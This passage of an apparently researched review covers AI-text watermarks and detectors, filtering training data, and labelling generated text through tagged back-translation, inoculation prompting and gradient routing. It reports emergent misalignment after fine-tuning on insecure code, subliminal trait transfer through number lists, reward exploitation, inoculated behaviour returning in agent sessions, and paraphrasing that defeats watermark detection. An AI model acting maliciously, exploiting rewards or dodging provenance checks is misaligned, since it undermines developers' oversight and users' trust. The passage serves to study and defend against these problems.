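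The tokens a watermarked model chooses tend to have high secret numbers. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text, where R is each token's secret number. The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and 1.5 per token where a watermarked model chose between two equally likely tokens. If the model made such a choice for all 200 tokens of a passage, the total would be about 300, compared with 200 (give or take 14) for unmarked text. If it made only 20 such choices and the other tokens were certain, the total would be about 210, which is too close to 200 to show that the passage is watermarked.

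For the same reason, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) warns that detection is weak for short passages, strictly factual text and code. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in Gemini. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's requirement to mark generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

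False alarms are rare if the test is well designed. When Sander and colleagues ran their watermark detectors on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages, the false-alarm rate never exceeded the chosen level. Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem, because each company has its own key and can filter out its own model's text but needs other companies' detection tools to find text from their models. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the watermark off, and most of the generated text already on the web has no watermark.

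### Traces in models trained on marked text

A watermark can pass to a student model, much as a preference for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, with and without a green-list watermark. They fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs. To look for traces of the watermark, they gave the student new watermarked text and counted how often its top prediction was a green token.

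When 5% of the training text was marked, the student favoured green tokens so often that the probability of this happening by chance was below 1 in 100,000. If the tester could only send the student prompts and read its answers, about 10% of the text had to be marked. Further training on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it.

The trace was extremely strong when the watermark used one preceding token but almost vanished when it used four, even though all the training text was marked. This is because each sequence of four tokens occurs so rarely that the student model hardly learns what should follow it.

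The test can also flag a model that wasn't trained on marked text. A model given marked text as input may copy a green token from a few lines earlier, and the test gave strong false alarms when it counted such repeats. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another problem with text marked by choosing among finished versions, as Google's program did. The chosen versions contain unusually many green tokens, so any model that predicts the text well will predict green tokens too.

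More recent watermarks also leave traces in models trained on watermarked text. In the TextSeal experiments, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on about 2,000 to 2,400 mathematical solutions from a larger model showed clear traces of each of the three watermarks tested, including SynthID-Text. A developer could use such a test to check whether a prospective teacher model had learned from the developer's own earlier models, but the test doesn't identify which documents to remove.

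These experiments trained students for only one round. Liu and Han found that repeated training on text made with the same random numbers can cause very fast collapse. A watermark with a fixed key also reuses its random numbers, though only when the preceding few tokens are the same, so the effect of many rounds of training on watermarked text is worth testing.

### Detection without a watermark

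Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on features of the writing itself. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several statistical detectors, most of which rely on generated text being unusually predictable to language models. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how its probability changes. A model's own wording tends to be near a local peak of probability, so most changes make it less probable. Binoculars compares the passage's perplexity under two closely related models, which helps correct for subjects that are predictable whoever writes about them.

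Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Drayson and colleagues trained one on text from people and from 27 language models. It correctly classified 94.8% of new texts of the same kinds. On texts from unfamiliar subject areas, with the generated ones written by GPT-4, which was not in the training data, it correctly classified only 86.1%. A detector may therefore do worse on later models than on the ones its developers tested.

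### What a filter leaves and what it discards

Suppose that 30% of a corpus of 1,000 documents is generated, and that a detector catches 90% of generated documents while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones. It removes 270 of the 300 generated documents and 35 of the 700 human ones. Of the 695 that remain, 30 are generated, or about 4%. The result looks worse when there is less generated text to find:

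| Generated share before | Generated share after | Human share of what is discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 85% |

*Calculated for a detector that catches 90% of generated text and wrongly flags 5% of human text.*

Losing a random 5% of the human text would matter little, but detectors that look for predictable writing will tend to flag people who write predictably. Suppose second-language writers produce 5% of a corpus, and a detector flags 43% of their work and 3% of everyone else's. The filter would remove 5% of the text overall but nearly half of the second-language writing, which is part of the tail it was supposed to protect.

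Myakala and colleagues raise this concern about writing by non-native speakers and about plain-language and accessibility material, neither of which they tested. Their method, SynthSentry, scores whole collections of documents instead of single ones. It uses the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls off towards the rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. It then measures how far these three numbers, f, lie from their averages μ in a reference sample of human text:

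$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

The matrix Σ records how much each measure normally varies and how the measures vary together. If three unrelated measures are two, one and zero standard deviations from their averages, s is the square root of 5, or about 2.2.

The results are preliminary. In 36 tiny artificial corpora, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of generated text, but vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. The "generated" sentences were repetitive templates the researchers had written, so their narrow vocabulary was easy to spot. Text from a good language model would be harder to detect.

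With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, the method flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample brought the rate to between 4.4 and 6.7% in every field. Most of these samples came from templates, so the figures are better evidence that calibration matters than of how often real contracts or medical notes would be flagged.

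Removing too much text can harm a model, as a small training test showed. The researchers mixed statements of eight invented facts with generated text, removed the highest-scoring parts and trained a model on the rest. The generated text had not stopped the model from learning the facts, so removing it brought no benefit. Removing 75% of the material also deleted some of the factual statements, and the model remembered fewer facts.

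### Weighting texts instead of removing them

A developer doesn't have to keep or discard each text outright. Drayson and colleagues used their detector's estimate q, the probability that a text is generated, to decide how often the text should appear in the training data:

$$\text{weight} \propto (1-q)^b$$

A text with q = 0.2 is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9 when b = 1, and 64 times as likely when b = 2. The researchers allowed at most ten copies of any text.

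They tested this with GPT-2 and SmolLM2 in a version of the loop from their decoding experiments. In the main test, each generation's pool was half human texts and half texts from the previous model. With top-k sampling, GPT-2's final perplexity was 4.5% lower than that of a model trained on the whole pool, and with plain sampling it was 25.7% lower. For SmolLM2, the improvement was only 1.5 to 2.5%.

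The weighted sample gave better results than training on the human half alone, so using a perfect detector to remove every generated text would have given worse results. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is useful. The amount of training may also have helped. Their method drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, or three for every text in the human half, and many were probably repeats of human texts. In the TinyStories experiment described earlier, repeating the original stories helped more than adding generated ones. Both models were also small, with 117 and 360 million parameters.

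### Paraphrased and mixed text

Editing weakens every kind of detection, though not equally. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages with a target of 1% false alarms, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed. If all the generated text in the 30% example carried this watermark, filtering would reduce its share to 8% if the text were unedited, but only to 26% if it were edited this much. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

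Rewriting also makes it harder to tell which model wrote a text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven models wrote a passage about financial risk. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, but fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased them and to 29% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. A developer trying to avoid text from a particular teacher model, because of the traits it might pass on, could therefore miss much of that text once someone has rewritten it.

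In the same study, a classifier still distinguished generated passages from human ones almost perfectly, even after rewriting. But the generated passages were summaries, while the human ones were paragraphs cut from company reports. Armstrong acknowledges that the classifier may have learned to recognise the type of document instead of its author.

Many texts have no single author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry Claude's watermark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. According to Anthropic, light proofreading leaves few traces, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A filter that removes watermarked text would therefore discard the English version of a journalist's Tagalog report if Claude had translated it. This might be right for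 a translation system, which would otherwise learn from machine translations, but a model that needs to know what happened in Manila would lose the journalist's reporting.

TextSeal can locate watermarked passages even when 90% of a document is unmarked, so a developer could remove a few paragraphs and keep the rest. But if a local historian learns the wrong date for the Tarnwick bridge from a chatbot and repeats it in their own words, neither style detectors nor watermark detectors can tell that the error came from a chatbot.

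### Archives from before 2022

The simplest filter is the date a crawler saved a web page. Copies saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain little text from modern language models, so a developer can use them without running a detector. The filter must use the date of the saved copy because a page can change after the date printed on it. Such archives are also useful for calibrating SynthSentry, which compares text with a sample of older human writing. Myakala and colleagues warn that some fields, such as clinical records, may not have enough of this writing.

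But old archives also contain machine-written text. Venugopal found that machine translation already supplied up to half of the data for some language pairs in 2011, so the problem was worst in languages with little text. A cutoff date also discards all later human writing, however good. If a language's speakers have only recently begun to publish much online, that later writing could be most of the human text available.

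### Origin and usefulness

All these methods are designed to identify a text's source. Armstrong also tested whether this information helps in choosing training data. In each of three rounds, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote 160 passages, and a rule chose 80 of them for retraining. One rule kept the passages that the source classifier attributed with the least confidence. Another kept those that a separate model rated most predictable.

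The two rules had fewer than half of their chosen passages in common, but the models deteriorated at about the same rate. Perplexity on human text rose by 7.4 points per round under the source rule, 7.5 under the predictability rule, and 7.4 when passages were chosen at random. The study had only five series per rule and could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points per round or more, so one rule might still be somewhat better.

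The experiment suggests that when all the available text is generated, a passage's resemblance to a known model's writing is a poor guide to its value. It gives no reason to stop using provenance filters for their usual purpose, separating generated text from human text, because every candidate passage was generated and so that use wasn't tested.

In larger collections, too, a text's origin does not always predict its usefulness. A filter that removed all machine-written text would discard the rephrased web pages that sped up training in the experiments described earlier, but keep human-written spam. Even filtering for quality may matter less as training budgets grow, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). However, that study used web pages from before 2023, which probably contain little AI-generated text, so its result may not apply to newer crawls.

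## Labelling generated text to confine its effects

A filter either keeps a text in the training set or discards it. Ring-fencing is a compromise in which the developer keeps generated text but marks it, for example with a reserved token at the start. The model can then learn to write differently after the mark, and the developer leaves the mark out of prompts when the model is deployed.

Let h be the distribution of human text, g the distribution of generated text and λ the generated share of the data. Without labels, a perfect learner ends up with a mixture of the two:

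$$p(x) = (1-\lambda)\,h(x) + \lambda\,g(x)$$

With labels, it learns them separately:

$$p(x \mid \text{label}) = g(x), \qquad p(x \mid \text{no label}) = h(x)$$

In the Tarnwick example, a model trained on ten correct human pages and forty generated ones, eight of them wrong, gave the wrong answer, 1894, with probability 0.16. Labelling the forty generated pages raises that probability to 0.2 when the label is present and lowers it to zero when it is absent.

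Real networks use the same weights in both cases, so labelled text can still affect what they write without the label. Leakage is the size of that effect. For any behaviour B, such as giving the wrong year,

$$\text{leakage} = P_{H+G}(B \mid \text{no label}) - P_{H}(B \mid \text{no label})$$

where the first model trained on human text plus labelled generated text and the second on the human text alone. Zero leakage for every behaviour would make the labelled text useless, because users would never benefit from it. Developers want the knowledge in generated text to leak while its flaws stay behind the label.

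### How a habit crosses the boundary

Leakage depends on how much training changes the weights that labelled and unlabelled replies share. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and the log-odds of mentioning goblins are a in an unlabelled reply and a + b in a labelled one. At first goblins appear in 1% of both, so a is −4.6 and b is zero. The model then trains only on labelled replies, 10% of which mention goblins. To match that rate, a + b has to rise by 2.4, and training raises each weight by 1.2 because they contribute equally. Because a has risen, goblins now appear in 3.2% of unlabelled replies too.

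Mixing in enough unlabelled replies, 1% of which mention goblins, would prevent this by pulling a back down, so that b accounts for the whole increase. Tagging in machine translation works roughly this way. Inoculation prompting instead uses a label that already makes the model mention goblins, such as an instruction to do so. If the model then mentions goblins in 10% of replies, its predictions already fit the data and neither weight changes. Gradient routing stops labelled examples from changing a.

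### Tagged back-translation

Researchers have studied labels most thoroughly in machine translation. A system that translates English into German learns from sentence pairs, but human translations are scarce, while German text is plentiful. In back-translation, developers train a model in the reverse direction, use it to translate German text into English, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. Each new pair matches a generated English sentence with its human-written German original.

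In 2018 Edunov and colleagues found that back-translation worked better if they dropped and shuffled words in the generated sentences. They thought the noise helped by making the sentences more varied. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that the noise helped only by showing the model which sentences were generated. Instead of adding noise, they put a reserved token before each generated sentence, which worked at least as well.

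| Training data | English–German | English–French | English–Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 32.05 | 32.8 | 28.3 |
| With unmarked back-translations | 33.12 | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| With noised back-translations | 34.70 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.83 | 34.1 | 33.0 |

*BLEU scores from Caswell and colleagues. The German and French figures are averages over several test sets.*

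The French results come from one run per method and were lower than published scores, so the researchers suspected a fault in their set-up. A further German experiment supports their explanation that noise works as a label. When they also added noise to the human sentences, it no longer distinguished them from the generated ones, and the score fell to 32.07. Adding the tag raised it to 33.53.

Caswell's team also tried a short form of recursive training. They used the English–Romanian model to create data for a better Romanian–English model, which then created data for a new English–Romanian one. The new model scored 0.7 points higher than the first with tags and 1.0 higher with noise, but no higher with unmarked data. Human pairs stayed in the mixture throughout. A similar test in German showed no gain or loss with tags, and the team warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few experiments.

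Adding the tag to ordinary test sentences showed that the model had learned the flaws of the generated text. The average German score fell by 2.9 points. The share of output words copied from the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translated data. The model also left its output in English about twice as often.

More detailed labels helped a little more. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system for about 200 languages, compared one tag for all secondary data with three tags, one for sentence pairs found automatically on the web and one for back-translations from each of two types of system. The average chrF++ score, which measures overlap in characters and words, was 42.8 without tags, 44.0 with one tag and 44.2 with three for translation from English. Into English, the scores were 54.8, 55.5 and 55.9. Human evaluators can often notice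 a difference of 0.5, so having a tag at all probably mattered more to readers than having three.

### What the tag holds back

Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, came closest to measuring leakage directly. They split the test sentences into those originally written in the source language, which are the kind most users want to translate, and those that people had translated into that language. Translated text, or translationese, tends to be simpler and more standardised, much like machine output.

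On unlabelled original English sentences from a 2014 test set, the English–French system scored 38.2 when trained without back-translations. Adding untagged back-translations cut the score to 26.1, while adding tagged ones raised it to 39.7. From French into English, even with tags, back-translations still lowered scores on original text by up to 1.0 point.

These scores may exaggerate the damage. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, also found that unmarked back-translations lowered BLEU on original French text. But people rated the translations almost as accurate as before (4.15 out of 5, down from 4.18) and more fluent (4.05, up from 3.87). A translation can score lower on BLEU because its wording differs from the reference, even if readers prefer it.

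A larger obstacle to applying these results to recursive training is that in back-translation the model reads generated English but learns to write human German, whereas a language model trained on its own output learns to write generated text. The closer parallel is forward translation, in which the German half of each pair is machine-made. When Caswell's team tagged that data too, the tag made no substantial difference, and scores were often about 0.2 points lower with it.

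Labels can sometimes separate two styles of output. Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, trained a classifier to recognise original French and used it to tag the French half of human sentence pairs. They then trained a translation model on the tagged pairs and used the tag to request original-style French. Raters found its output more fluent than an untagged model's in 31.9% of cases and less fluent in 26.6%. Its accuracy rating was also higher, at 4.72 out of 6 compared with 4.51. The training text was mostly human, so the experiment shows that a label can control style but not that it can confine a model's own mistakes.

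### Separate phases instead of labels

A developer can also train a model on the two kinds of text in separate stages. In *Tag-less Back-Translation*, Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Garba (2019) trained small translation models on back-translated pairs until the models stopped improving, and then on human-translated pairs only.

| Training | Vietnamese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 22.22 | 20.95 |
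| Mixed, unmarked | 25.28 | 25.87 |
| Mixed, tagged | 25.05 | 27.75 |
| Generated pairs, then human pairs | 26.83 | 28.83 |

*BLEU scores from Abdulmumin and colleagues.*

The order of the training data mattered a great deal. A Vietnamese–English model trained on the human pairs first and the generated pairs second scored 18.91, worse than a model trained without generated text. Developers usually train chat models in this less favourable order, since they add generated responses mainly during fine-tuning.

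The advantage of separate phases over tags was less secure. In German, separate phases beat tagging only when the vocabulary was built from both datasets; with a vocabulary based on the generated pairs, they scored 26.03, below tagging. The models were also small and trained on about 150,000 human pairs or fewer. In *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019), the team preferred tags for each source of text to a final training phase because tags were easier to configure and worked better on text from other domains.

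### Labels in pretraining

Labels in pretraining can identify a text's source instead of its type. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported that a model trained on invented biographies mixed with junk text stored more knowledge when each text began with a domain name such as wikipedia.org. The model learned which domains were rich in knowledge without anyone marking the junk. The experiment addressed a similar problem, poor text using up a model's capacity, but it did not test the method on the model's own output.

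Other researchers have labelled pretraining text by quality or safety. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labelled passages as good or bad according to an automatic score, then had the model write after the "good" label. Ring-fencing could work the same way, with a label for human text that is also added to users' prompts. Without it, a prompt would be unfamiliar to a model that had seen a label on every document.

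### Inoculation prompting

A label can also be an instruction that accounts for the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model as usual on examples with an added system prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, then leave the prompt out when they use the model.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The training prompt told the model that it always responded in Spanish. When the system prompt at test time asked only for a helpful and concise assistant, the model gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English. A second model, whose training prompt described the capitals instead, gave 96% of its answers in ordinary Spanish. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of either style. The result depended on the wording of the test prompt. Without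 the request to be concise, the first model used capitalised English only 35% of the time.

Another test was closer to labelling only the generated text in a mixed dataset, because only half of its data carried a label. GPT-4.1 trained on equal amounts of Spanish and French answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish half of the training data included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French if the prompt lacked that instruction.

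Tan's team also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" prevented nearly all of this. Neither a meaningless token nor a prompt that mentioned writing code but not the fault had this effect.

In translation, a meaningless token was enough, probably because some of the training examples were unlabelled. A translation model sees human-translated pairs without the token and can learn the contrast, but every example of insecure code carried the same prompt. No example showed how the model should behave without that prompt, so the prompt had to rely on something the model already knew.

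A further experiment supports this explanation. Tan's team first taught a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." Bob continued to speak Spanish. Without the first stage, the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, and the same training made Bob speak German.

The team also tried the method on a model's own output. They prompted GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers, and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10% before training. Inoculation seemed to reduce this subliminal transfer, but Tan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

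An inoculation prompt confines only the trait it describes. Models trained on insecure code under the "evil" prompt were rarely malicious once the prompt was removed, but they still wrote insecure code. A developer would therefore have to know about a flaw before writing a prompt for it, which is hard when the flaw is a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

The prompt also has to make the model show the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to do so, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt and got the most misalignment by asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor". They cite Wichers and colleagues, who found that a prompt tends to inoculate better the more strongly it brings out the trait before fine-tuning.

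### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls which weights a labelled text can change. Training normally calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, which is the gradient, and moves every weight accordingly. The method that Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 multiplies each of these updates by a mask:

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\; m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

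Here θᵢ is one weight, η the step size and ℓ(x) the error on text x. For generated text, the mask m is 1 for a reserved group of weights and 0 for the rest. After training, the developer can delete the reserved group. In the goblin example, the whole increase of 2.4 would go into b, and deleting b would return the model to mentioning goblins in 1% of replies.

The method may still work when some labels are missing. Tan and colleagues describe traits being "absorbed" into the reserved part of a network. If the reserved weights are active throughout training and already predict a trait, an unlabelled example of it leaves little error for the other weights to correct.

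However, deleting those weights also deletes any useful knowledge they hold. Gradient routing is therefore better suited to text with a known fault than to a large collection of rephrased web pages that a developer wants the model to learn from. Cloud's team tested it on other problems, such as removing a model's knowledge of a chosen subject, but not on recursive training.

### Where the boundary fails

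Missing labels weaken every version of ring-fencing. If a detector finds 36 of the 40 generated Tarnwick pages, the other four join the ten human pages as unlabelled text. On average, about 0.8 pages out of those 14 would give the wrong year, so the model would write 1894 with probability 0.06 when generating without the label. That is still better than 0.16 with no labels. Mistakenly labelling a human page does less harm than deleting it, because the model can still learn from it.

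A label that tracks the wrong property can be worse than no label. Riley's team tried to tag translationese by comparing the lengths of the two sentences in each pair. The tag had the opposite of the expected effect and changed some scores by about seven points.

There also has to be enough unlabelled text to maintain the model's ordinary behaviour. When Marie's team increased the back-translations from 25 million sentences to as many as 150 million, tags still reduced the damage, but scores stayed below those with fewer back-translations. With only 200,000 human pairs, the tag hardly mattered, because the original system was so weak that even untagged back-translations improved it greatly. Labelling is therefore most useful to developers who already have a lot of human text. It would not help much with a bridge that Tarnwick opened in 2026 if models had written nearly every page about it.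 The model would have little unlabelled text about the bridge to learn from, so nearly anything it could tell users would have to come from the labelled pages, including their mistakes.

Rewards can also spread a habit beyond the prompt used in training. OpenAI rewarded playful answers only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins rose in nearly the same proportion without it. In the two-weight model, most of the increase would have gone into a, the weight that both kinds of reply share. The reward did not discourage goblins elsewhere, and the prompt called for playfulness without mentioning creatures. Tan's results suggest that a prompt naming the habit might have confined it better. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which similar prompts made models exploit faulty rewards less in reinforcement learning.

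Even when labelling has confined a habit well, the habit can return if a prompt resembles the labelled text. Bogoychev and Sennrich trained a French–English model on generated pairs and had it start each translation by naming the language the text was first written in. It was right for 83% of the training sentences and 69% of new test sentences, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model can therefore recognise differences between generated and human text without a label, and it could respond to those differences as it would to a label.

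*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found something similar in Qwen2.5 models. Inoculated behaviour came back more strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. This similarity predicted the return better than shared wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours. If the pattern holds more widely, long agent sessions are a likely place for inoculated behaviour to return, because most of what an agent reads there is unlabelled text it wrote itself.
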